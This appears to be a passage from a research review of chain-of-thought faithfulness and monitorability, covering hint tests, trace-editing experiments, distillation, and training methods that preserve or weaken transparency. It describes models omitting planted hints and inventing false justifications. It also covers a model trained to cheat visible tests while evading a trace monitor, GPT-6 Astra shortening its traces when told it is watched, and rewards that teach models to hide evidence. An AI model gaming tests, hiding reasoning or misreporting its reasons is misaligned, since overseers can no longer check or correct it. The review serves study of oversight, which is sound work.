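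Valid traces also became rarer on problems harder than those in training. In a separate experiment, 88% of correct paths had a valid trace when the search was of a familiar length, but only 52% did when it was longest. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on random walls from 56% to 89%, but its share of valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. The Wilson model's share stayed at about 98%. So reviewers should sample hard questions, and sample again after each training stage.

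Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to technical reasoning in words. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after fine-tuning an existing model with 8 billion parameters on the mazes. *Position* (2025), an essay from the same research group, also cites Dualformer, a system that improved after training on search logs with steps arbitrarily removed. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, by contrast, irrelevant steps sharply reduced accuracy. A model can learn to find a path through a maze at least partly without the log, but a bond price is hard to produce without the intermediate values.

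### One text or two

Bhambri and colleagues conclude in their companion paper that developers should use traces only to improve a model's performance, and produce explanations for users separately. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models already work roughly like this, with a summary for people alongside the trace. The main argument for this separation is that the model can explore at whatever length it needs while the user gets something short.

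The opposing view is that the model should write its trace for the reader from the start, and *ReFIne* trains models to do this. The main reason, given by Nwadike and colleagues, is that observable steps let people inspect the reasoning and find where it failed. An explanation written afterwards is a second text that may contain its own errors.

Two examples that Bhambri and colleagues showed their readers illustrate the danger. The first question is which offices Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau held while he sat in Canada's House of Commons. R1's trace correctly lists two within the given dates, Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate. The explanation keeps only the first, on the grounds that nobody can sit in both chambers, so it contradicts the answer it is meant to explain. In the second example, R1's trace includes only the fact that the French politician Gilbert Collard joined a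 new party in 2022, but the summary also places this after his time in the European Parliament. Readers still gave summaries and explanations more than 4 out of 5 for consistency with the facts.

In the revised version of *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri and colleagues are more moderate and call for training methods that balance performance with readability. Their results are compatible with this, since readers rated the summaries well and the summaries trained students better than the rule-built traces did. A bank or an engineering firm has good reason to show users a shorter text but little reason to give up on a readable trace behind it, because reviewers need something to check the short text against. A developer who uses both should have reviewers mark every claim in the short text that is missing from the trace or contradicts it, and should report the share of claims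 marked next to the readability scores.

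## Testing whether the steps drive the answer

Researchers cannot tell whether a reasoning trace is faithful just by reading it, so they alter the trace or the question and see how this affects the answer.

### How the tests work

Lanham and colleagues proposed several of these tests in 2023 and tried them on Anthropic's Claude models. For the two-year bond, the main ones would look like this:

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result if the trace is faithful |
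|---|---|---|
| Cutting | Stops the trace after 4.81 and asks for the price | The model can no longer give 101.89 |
| Filler | Replaces the steps with "..." | The model can no longer give 101.89 |
| Error | Changes 97.08 to 87.08 and lets the model continue | The price becomes 91.89 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the steps but keeps their content | The price stays at 101.89 |
| Hint | Adds to the question that a professor thinks the price is 102.03 | If the model switches to 102.03, its trace mentions the professor |

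The hint test checks whether the trace mentions a hint that the tester planted, counting only the questions on which the hint changed the answer. The tester does not edit the trace.

Researchers score shortened traces in different ways. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) add the steps one at a time, record the probability the model assigns to its final answer, and use the area above the resulting curve as the score. If the probability is 0.2 with no steps, 0.4 after the first of two steps and 1 after the second, the area is 0.5. If it is 1 from the start, the area is 0 and the trace counts as unfaithful. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) look for the earliest step after which the model gives its final answer. If that is step 3 of 4, they count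 75% of the trace as faithful.

Ley and colleagues illustrate the cutting test with 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. If the model cannot give 120 after writing out only 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, but can once it has all the steps, the trace is probably faithful. But most current models have surely seen the value of 5! many times, so they would fail this test even if the trace set out the multiplication correctly.

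### When 150 of 200 answers stay the same

Suppose a developer removes the steps from 200 traces and asks the model to answer directly. If 150 answers stay the same, the steps changed at most 50 of the 200 answers.

The true figure may be lower, because some answers change whenever a model runs twice. The developer can check this by running the model again with its steps in place. If 10 answers change in that rerun, the steps probably account for only about 40 of the 50.

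The model may also have needed its steps on more than the 50 questions where its answer changed. If the questions have four options and the model guesses when it has no steps, it will pick its original answer a quarter of the time. The 50 changed answers could then come from about 67 guesses, with the other 17 matching the original answer by chance.

The task may have been easy, so the unchanged answers don't show that the other traces are deceptive. If 140 of the 150 unchanged answers are right, the model can probably solve those questions without writing any steps, as with 5! or the two-year bond. The steps would then be unnecessary, but they may still describe the method the model used internally, and the test can't show whether they do.

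Unchanged answers are more suspicious if most of them are wrong. Something other than the steps, such as a preference for the first option, may have determined the answer, with the trace serving only to justify it. Even correct answers prove little on credit decisions, because always predicting repayment is usually right. A developer should therefore report the accuracy without steps alongside the share of unchanged answers, and compare that accuracy with the results of guessing or always giving the most common answer.

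In an early study, Lanham and colleagues found that on many tasks, larger models depended less on their traces than smaller ones did. Easy tasks may also explain this result, since a larger model can solve more questions without writing anything down.

### Editing steps that the model needs

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, avoided this problem by choosing a task that models cannot do without written steps. Each problem places the letters A to D in four boxes and lists between 2 and 24 swaps. The model writes the new arrangement after every swap, and Xin replaces one of these arrangements with a wrong one. Here is a short example:

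| Step | Original trace | Edited trace |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | D C A B (inserted) |
| Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | D C B A |

The model receives the edited trace up to and including the inserted line and continues from there. It has followed the edit if it ends with D C B A, and has ignored or repaired the edit if it ends with B C D A.

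Without written steps, the more capable models averaged 4.1% on problems with four or more swaps. Random guessing would score 4.2%, because four letters have 24 possible arrangements. Only problems with two swaps were sometimes solvable without steps, and the largest model got 58% of those right.

Xin tested 25 openly available models. The Qwen3 family allows the cleanest comparison because each size comes in both a base version, which has only had pre-training, and a post-trained version.

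| Parameters | Steps right before the edit: base / post-trained | Followed the edit: base / post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 21.6% / 22.5% | 15.9% / 17.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 53.3% / 93.4% | 38.4% / 85.4% |
| 4 billion | 96.6% / 96.2% | 93.1% / 91.3% |
| 8 billion | 97.9% / 88.8% | 93.4% / 94.1% |
| 14 billion | 99.8% / 99.9% | 97.3% / 99.6% |

In two other families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, larger models also followed edits more often. Xin concludes that larger models rely on their steps more, mainly because they are more capable, and that post-training has no separate effect. The one large gap between versions, at 1.7 billion parameters, coincides with a large gap in ability.

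The evidence for small models is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A model counts as following an edit only if it carries out every remaining swap correctly. The smallest base model returned to the true arrangement in 4% of edited runs and produced some other wrong arrangement in 77%. It couldn't do the task without steps, which rules out a hidden calculation, so it probably read the edited line and then made a mistake. Xin also repeated the analysis using only problems where the model's own earlier steps were right. The trend remained, but the model could still get later swaps wrong. It is safer to conclude that larger models carry out written steps more reliably, and that no tested model could reach the answer another way.

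The finding about post-training is also narrow. Xin switched off the mode in which Qwen3 writes long traces and fixed the format with three worked examples in the prompt, so the results provide little evidence about models trained to reason at length.

Edits to technical traces are harder to interpret because a capable model can recalculate from the numbers in the original question. Xin cites a study in which larger models recovered better from errors that researchers had inserted into mathematical traces. If a model openly corrects the 87.08 in the bond trace, it has read the step, but if it gives 101.89 without comment, the step probably had no effect. Testers should therefore read the continuation as well as the final answer.

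### Fine-tuning experiments from 2024

Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one question set at a time: US medical licensing questions (MedQA), common-sense reading questions (CosmosQA) or school mathematics (GSM8K). They then cut, replaced or reworded the reasoning traces after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.

The small Llama model became less faithful after training on the medical or common-sense questions. It kept its answer more often than before when the later steps were missing, and less often when they were only reworded. The same pattern appeared with three numbers of trainable parameters. The two GPT models barely changed, which Lobo and colleagues attribute to the models' size.

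This decline does not show the effect of training on traces, because the medical and common-sense examples contained only answers. The researchers included steps only for GSM8K, where training on answers alone had failed to improve accuracy. Llama's traces were more faithful after training on GSM8K than on the other two sets. This is consistent with worked steps preserving faithfulness, but the sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

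An example from the paper, about a man with a painful eye, suggests what went wrong. After the medical fine-tuning, Llama wrote at least eight steps that all said roughly that the patient had serious eye trouble. Cutting such a trace short is unlikely to change the answer because the later steps add nothing. The original model's trace was not a reliable explanation either. It described an ulcer in a photograph that this text-only model never received, and it concluded that the patient had herpes simplex, but the model then chose the option for herpes zoster.

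Ley and colleagues trained models on traces they had selected for faithfulness. In one version, the model wrote ten traces per question and the researchers kept the one that scored best on the cutting test. The gains were marginal and did not carry over to different kinds of questions. These models are now old, and newer training methods meant to raise faithfulness may do better.

### Distilled models change their minds more

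Tests of distilled models are the most relevant to developers who train on a teacher's traces. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for an answer before and after they wrote a trace. Three were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three were ordinary instruction-following models, and two were reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning.

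The distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-following models and 24% for the reasoning models. The questions were multiple choice and mostly tested common sense or analytical reading, but they also included graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

A student that changes its answer this often clearly depends on its trace, but that may be because it has become bad at answering without one. The distilled models started out much less certain than the others, and the instruction-following models often matched their final accuracy with far less help from the steps. Training on traces may therefore have made the models more dependent on the steps without making them better at these tasks.

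The researchers also planted hints in the questions and tracked the probability of the hinted answer over the course of the trace. In some distilled models, traces that never acknowledged the hint still moved the model step by step towards the hinted answer, so a trace can influence the answer while leaving out an important reason for it. In the reasoning models, the probability was often high from the start, even when the trace acknowledged the hint, so a trace can also name the reason without having much influence on the answer.

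*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning best predicted faithfulness among the models it tested. As evidence that size matters less, it reports that a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 was more faithful than the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the smaller version was presumably distilled from it. If so, this comparison supports the finding on distillation at least as well as the claim about reinforcement learning.

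Differences between the tasks explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and Xin's finding that post-training makes no difference. None of the tested models could track four swaps without writing them down, so every model that could do the task had to use its steps. Models can often answer a common-sense question directly, and in those cases their training affects whether they do.

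### A phase of right answers with wrong traces

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, tracked how traces and answers were related during training. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities, such as their heights. One task was to name the tallest of three to five entities, and another was to put them in order. The model's trace listed the relevant values first. The test questions used entities that had not appeared in any worked example, although the model had learned the individual facts about them.

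The researchers measured how often the answer was right, and how often both the answer and the full trace were right. The difference between the two rates is how often the model gave a right answer with a faulty trace. This difference was near zero early in training, when the model could get neither the answer nor the trace right. It then peaked and shrank as the traces caught up. On harder problems, the peak was higher and the traces took longer to catch up.

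Pengmei and colleagues call this a phase of unfaithfulness, in which the model finds shortcuts to the answer before it follows the steps. Some of the gap may have simpler causes. A model that picks one of three entities at random is right a third of the time. But guessing cannot explain the whole gap, which grew with the number of entities even though a random choice becomes less likely to be right. For the ordering task, the answer score gave partial credit but the combined score did not, which produces a gap even without shortcuts. The measure shows whether traces and answers were right together, but it cannot show whether one produced the other, because the researchers did not alter any steps to obtain it.

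This is one of the few studies that vary the amount of trace data. It used between 3.6 and 12.6 worked examples per basic fact, or about 72,000 to 252,000 in total. The model learned faster with more examples. With three entities to order, it reached half its final accuracy after 55,000 training steps instead of 86,000. But more examples also widened the temporary gap in the task of naming the tallest or shortest. If this pattern holds for real models, a developer who stops training as soon as accuracy looks good may get a model whose traces are still unreliable, even with plenty of data.

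The opposite also happened, with correct steps followed by wrong answers. When the task was to find the one entity that met two conditions, the model's intermediate steps were right 93% of the time but its answers only 1%. The model had learned to write the candidate lists but not to find the entity that appeared in both.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

The best-known evidence against faithful traces is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2025. The researchers added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in file metadata and information that the model should not have had. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

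The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that named it, so length does not indicate openness. In another test, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often made up false arguments for the wrong answer, according to a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026).

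Later tests found a much wider range of acknowledgment rates. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 open models on 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of such cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. Young reports that training method and model family predicted these rates better than model size did.

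Acknowledgement rates depend heavily on the details of the test. Young's earlier work applied three detection methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The type of hint also matters. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The result depends even more on which text the tester searches. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final texts that followed. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final texts are shorter and leave out many things. Either way, a bank that sees only the final text would miss most of these influences.

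### Faithful without naming the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to the hint experiments in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. They argue that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They accept that some traces are unfaithful, but object to concluding this from the omission alone.

The bond example shows how a trace can reflect a hint without mentioning it. Suppose the hint is that a professor thinks the price is 102.03. The model might divide by 1.08 in its trace and reach that price. The trace does not mention the professor, but its faulty division may have produced the answer.

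Zaman and Srivastava tested for this with a method called causal mediation analysis. They put the trace that the model wrote under the influence of the hint next to the original question, without the hint, and measured how much more likely the hinted answer became:

indirect effect = p(hinted answer | original question, hinted trace) − p(hinted answer | original question, original trace)

For comparison, they measured the hint's direct effect by adding it to the question and keeping the original trace. In an invented example, the probability of 102.03 might be 5% with the original question and trace, 60% with the hinted trace, and 15% with only the hint added. The indirect effect would then be 55 percentage points and the direct effect 10, so most of the hint's influence would come through the written steps.

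In experiments with three small models, the indirect effect of the professor's opinion was above zero on all three sets of questions. When a hint in the metadata gave the answer away, the direct effect was usually larger. In those cases, the trace was more likely to be a justification after the fact.

Results from other tests also conflicted with those of the hint test, which labelled at least 80% of the traces unfaithful in every setting with the small models. When the researchers replaced those traces with "...", the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. They also trained models to forget single steps, which changed Llama-3.2-3B's answer in at least half the cases they could test.

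Zaman and Srivastava's argument about sampling is less convincing. They had each model answer the same question many times and counted how often at least one trace named the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, this rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces. But if each trace independently had just a 13% chance of naming the hint, at least one of 16 would name it 89% of the time. Random mentions would therefore produce the same kind of steady rise, contrary to the paper's claim. A customer or reviewer also normally sees only one trace.

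Their automatic judge also identified only 31% of the traces that named the hint, so some of the "silent" traces did mention it. The researchers repeated the filler and forgetting tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the results held.

The reply weakens the claim that most traces have no effect on the answer, but the omissions can still do harm. If an applicant's postcode leads a lender's model to rate her debts as riskier, the written argument about debts may drive the rejection, but she and the regulator still need to know about the postcode.

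### Separate evidence for monitorability

Even a faithful trace helps observers only if they can understand it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues argue that researchers should test faithfulness and monitorability separately, citing one case in which a monitor failed and one in which it succeeded.

In the first case, a distilled 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek looked for security vulnerabilities in code. The researchers identified a pattern in its activations that correlated with finding one. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. They take this as some evidence that the written analysis reflects the model's computation.

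Three OpenAI models then labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect, given the code, the trace, the model's answer and the right answer. Their majority label matched the human label in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched it in 53%. In one case, all three accepted an analysis's false claim that hidden null characters in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. The functions involved all stop at the same character, so this would not happen.

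The second case used a false expert opinion as a hint in multiple-choice questions. A monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases as influenced by the hint or not, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the trace was not needed. The researchers then tried seven ways to find a specific place in the model where the hint took effect, and all failed. About 73% of the traces in this test mentioned the expert, but the researchers could not show that these mentions described how the hint had worked.

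The conclusion is sound, but the code example supports it only weakly. Removing the pattern changed just four more verdicts than the most disruptive random pattern did, which is little evidence of faithfulness. The judges also had to decide whether a technical argument was correct, rather than spot misconduct. But many developers in finance or engineering need that kind of judgment, so the failure is relevant to them.

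A test by the UK's AI safety institute, AISI, raises a similar concern. GPT-6.2 Astra had to flag violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only a log of actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace, according to Exame. OpenAI does not give the number of cases or explain the difference. Persuasive reasoning in the trace may have made the monitor less likely to flag violations. In other experiments, reading traces helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

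Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that anyone making a claim about a trace should state which links they have tested: from the model's computation to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. They had not tested whether the answer depended on the trace in their own expert-opinion case, so they list that link as an assumption and suggest cutting or editing the traces to check it.

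### Technical tasks and differences in trace data

None of these studies tests faithfulness on finance or engineering problems, and the technical questions they do use are mostly multiple choice.

| Study | Tasks | Differences in the trace data |
|---|---|---|
| Ley and colleagues | Reasoning, mathematics and factual questions | Traces selected for faithfulness or not |
| Lobo and colleagues | Medicine, common sense, school mathematics | Steps only in the mathematics set |
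| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Common sense, analytical reading, graduate science | No controlled difference |
| Pengmei and colleagues | Invented facts | 3.6 to 12.6 worked examples per fact |
| Zaman and Srivastava | School science, common sense | None |
| Young | General knowledge, graduate science | No controlled difference |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Code security, general knowledge, graduate science | None |
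| Xin | Box swaps | None |

Pengmei and colleagues varied the amount of trace data, but they used invented facts and did not alter steps to measure how much the answers depended on them. Ley and colleagues varied one aspect of quality and found little effect. Valmeekam and colleagues and Bhambri and colleagues both varied quality more by using corrupted traces, but they measured whether the resulting traces were correct, not whether those traces drove the answers.

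A developer could fill this gap for one field at moderate cost. They would fine-tune copies of the same model on the same bond questions with no traces, 1,000 traces and 10,000 traces, and train further copies on traces with a known share of false steps. They would then cut and edit the traces that each copy produces on new questions, including some too hard for the model to answer directly. With 200 questions per copy, differences of less than about nine percentage points could be due to chance, so detecting a small effect would take considerably more questions.

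## Training choices that preserve or weaken transparency

A developer who has a set of traces still has to choose a base model, a teacher, what to reward, and how long the model may reason. Each choice can change how much the finished model's traces reveal. This change can happen quickly, as it did in OpenAI's recent models.

### From 15% to 61% in six months

In March 2026, OpenAI measured chain-of-thought controllability by adding an instruction about the trace to questions from existing benchmarks. Some instructions demanded lowercase letters only, and others banned a word that the problem would normally call for. A version for the two-year bond might ask the model to find the price without using the word "coupon" in its reasoning. The 13 models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the rule and then went on breaking it. Telling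 them that someone was monitoring the trace raised compliance only slightly. (Press accounts differ on the range: The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* puts the top at 36.1%, while OpenAI's 15.4% is for current frontier models.)

OpenAI published a very different result in September, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. The rate was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. All three figures are for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, so they can be compared with each other. They are not directly comparable with the March range, because models have less control over longer traces.

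Some of Astra's behaviour in the same tests is more worrying than its compliance with instructions about lowercase letters. When researchers told it that they were monitoring its trace, it sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks it wrote only commands to its tools, so a monitor that reads traces would have had no trace to check. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

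OpenAI's *Safety Overview* gives some reasons for calm. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But the trend has continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that this model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests.

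### What pre-training and generated data change

OpenAI researchers Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data each affect controllability and what a model can solve without writing any steps. Their study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, was published on 10 November and, according to Inc. Russia, covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

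Better pre-training let models solve more without written steps. The researchers measured its quality by perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main test set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. If the November finding holds, the progress that makes models more capable also makes them less dependent on written reasoning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on perplexity limits and not cross them until monitoring improves.

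Some architectural changes have also made reasoning less transparent. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets a model compute for longer before it writes each token of its reasoning trace. The model can then do more between tokens, so readers see fewer of its steps.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The result on generated data matters most to developers who distil, because every trace they collect from a teacher is model-generated. But a frontier model's training data differs from 60,000 finance traces in amount and kind, and the study does not establish that a small student would change in the same way.

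The result on reinforcement learning seems to contradict OpenAI's own March study, in which the controllability of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Both results can be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. The OLMo model was trained on mathematics, with no reward for following instructions about wording. Training that rewards a model for following detailed instructions might well make it better at following them in its trace too, though this is a guess.

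Pachocki and colleagues warn that both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can price a bond without writing out its reasoning may still write out the discounting, and the ability to leave a word out of a trace may never be used to hide anything. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding a monitor. The researchers still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

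### Rewarding the answer and rewarding the trace

In the earlier example, a bond-pricing model copies the price from a file and its trace mentions the copying. If training rewards only the price, omitting that mention earns the model no extra reward. But if a grader also reads the trace and deducts a point for anything that looks like cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by calculating the price or by copying it without mentioning the file. The second way is often easier to learn, and it removes the evidence that a monitor needs.

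Not every reward on a trace creates this conflict. For example, the easiest way for a model to earn a reward for writing the correct present value of each payment is to calculate those values, which also helps it get the price right. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* uses this distinction to classify pairs of rewards before training. It reports that the classification predicted which pairs would damage monitorability in two tests, a coding task where the monitor looks for reasoning about planting a backdoor and a task that requires keeping track of coin flips. On this view, Fin-R1's reward for putting the reasoning in a marked section is fairly harmless, because the model can earn it without changing the content of its reasoning.

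In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) severely damaged a model's transparency on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs that pass a set of visible tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning traces, then picked a version that cheated often and hid it well. Its programs passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones in 86.3% of cases, and the monitor caught 1.4% of these cheats.

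### When OpenAI graded traces by accident

OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In 2026, it disclosed that some of the language models it used as graders were given transcripts that included the chain of thought for part of the training. The affected models include GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 Instant and two smaller ones. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research notes in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models.

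OpenAI's case rests on two observations. Seeing the trace had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed about the same over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

Redwood Research mostly accepts this and says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining doubt is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected traces and the grader marked it down each time, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing either of OpenAI's observations. Redwood puts the probability of something like this at roughly 3%.

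The size of the training run makes the possibility hard to dismiss. In this scenario, the grader would penalise 0.1% of 1.5% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times too high.) Redwood guesses that the run may have used ten trillion tokens, and 15 millionths of that would be 150 million tokens. In OpenAI's experiments, similar pressure did not noticeably change traces, and all but one experiment used more graded samples than the training of any released model. Redwood finds the experiments convincing for the properties they tested, such as how confident a trace sounds, but a habit of mentioning rare and alarming things might respond differently.

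Redwood also thinks that two ordinary practices may matter more than the accident. Training on earlier models' outputs can pass on their unrevealing traces, and rewarding the final text can affect the trace even if no grader reads it. A reader commenting on the review suggests that fine-tuning on traces from any model could teach a model that its reasoning ought to look nice, but guesses that this does little harm if the fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning usually comes first in technical fields, though nobody seems to have tested the guess there.

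### Shorter traces

Long traces cost money to generate, so developers often train models to reason more briefly. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three kinds of pressure on length:

- **ThinkPrune** cuts off every attempt at a fixed limit. An attempt that is already short enough feels no pressure.
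- **L1** puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.
- **A group penalty** rewards correct attempts for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

The researchers measured faithfulness by how much a trace helped another model predict the trained model's answers. The other model sees a question, the trained model's answer and its trace, then predicts the trained model's answer to a similar question. For example, it might see why the trained model rejected one loan applicant, then predict the decision on another with a higher income. If its predictions are right 60% of the time without the trace and 72% with it, the trace has raised accuracy by 12 of a possible 40 percentage points, for a score of 30%. The actual tests included predicting people's income and whether bank customers would respond to a marketing campaign.

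| Model | Method | Trace shorter by | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Group penalty | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Group penalty | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8% | No reduction |
| Olmo3-7B | ThinkPrune | 29% | 38.4% | No reduction |

The title is accurate but a little too reassuring, since the score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method. It fell mainly because the trained models had become less consistent, giving different answers when asked the same question again, rather than because steps were missing. If a model approves the same applicant in six runs out of ten, nobody can correctly predict its decision more than 60% of the time, however good the trace is. Across the 15 combinations, changes in the score correlated at 0.87 with changes in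 consistency and only 0.46 with changes in length.

In one of the medical tests, before L1 training with a medium budget, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and almost nobody else, and its traces gave glucose as the reason. After the training, it predicted diabetes for about half the patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose, but its traces still presented glucose as the main factor. The score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

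Such a change would matter to a bank because its model would treat identical applicants differently while giving each a sensible explanation. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer would make decisions more consistent, but would leave the bank with several reasoning traces for one decision. The main comparison is with the models before any of this training, so some of the inconsistency may come from the extra practice in mathematics rather than the pressure to be brief.

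Monitorability held up better. The researchers planted influences such as a user's political views or a claim that most colleagues favour option A, then checked whether a monitor could tell from the trace that the influence had changed the answer. Models acknowledged these influences about as often after training as before, except when the traces had become far shorter. The drop depended on how much the traces had shrunk, not on their final length.

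Anwar and colleagues found a clearer loss, on a different measure, when they trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly. They used a language model to grade the traces on Emmons and colleagues' scales for legibility and coverage, and the combined rating on GPQA fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. One sentence is enough to disclose that a model followed a colleague's opinion, but the full reasoning behind an answer in graduate-level physics takes much more room. Brevity is therefore a greater concern for developers whose reviewers check derivations than for those who only want to know about outside influences.

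### Blocking the route around the trace

A model given the bond question with a professor's guess of 102.03 can copy the guess directly from the question while its trace describes something else. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) try to make such copying less useful during training. They want the trace to be enough to determine the answer, the question to add nothing about the answer that the trace lacks, and changes to the trace to change the answer.

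Four methods keep the attempts and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning and change only how the model learns from them. A transformer reads earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The first method blocks attention from the answer tokens to the question while the training program computes the update, so the model learns to produce the answer from its reasoning trace. The second leaves the computation intact but prevents the update from strengthening the direct link between question and answer. The third lets only the trace tokens contribute to the update. The fourth adds a small disturbance, chosen to do the most damage, to the model's internal representation of the question, which makes it risky to rely on the question directly.

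The researchers tried these methods on arithmetic questions that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, and on faulty programs that a model could "repair" by hard-coding the answers to visible tests. They report that the models' traces disclosed such shortcuts more often. They also trained a model on ordinary mathematics and added wrong hints only during evaluation. Some of the methods made the model less likely to follow those hints.

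Even when a model reaches its answer through the trace, it generates each answer token using its internal representations of the trace's words, which can carry information from the question that the words themselves do not show. Jia and colleagues partly address this risk by having a separate model predict the answer from the text of the trace alone.

Their own measures of information flow have only modest support. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged 89.4% of the hints that changed its answer, with a distilled DeepSeek model, which acknowledged 54.3%. Most of the measures correctly ranked Qwen higher, but with only two models, a useless measure would do so half the time. One measure, which compares answers with and without access to the reasoning trace, wrongly ranked DeepSeek higher. This is another reason not to equate faithfulness with how much an answer changes when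 the trace is removed.

Blocking attention also requires extra computation, which grows with the square of the text's length. The third and fourth methods avoid this. When the answer cannot attend to the question, the model has to restate figures such as the 4% yield in its trace. This makes traces longer, but Wang and colleagues' equation experiments suggest that restating values can help a model with unfamiliar problems.

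### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues change the reward instead, without using a monitor or any labels. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same question. The reward for a trace is high if its own output is much more likely after that trace than after the others:

reward = log p(output | question, own trace) − log [average of p(output | question, trace) over all the traces]

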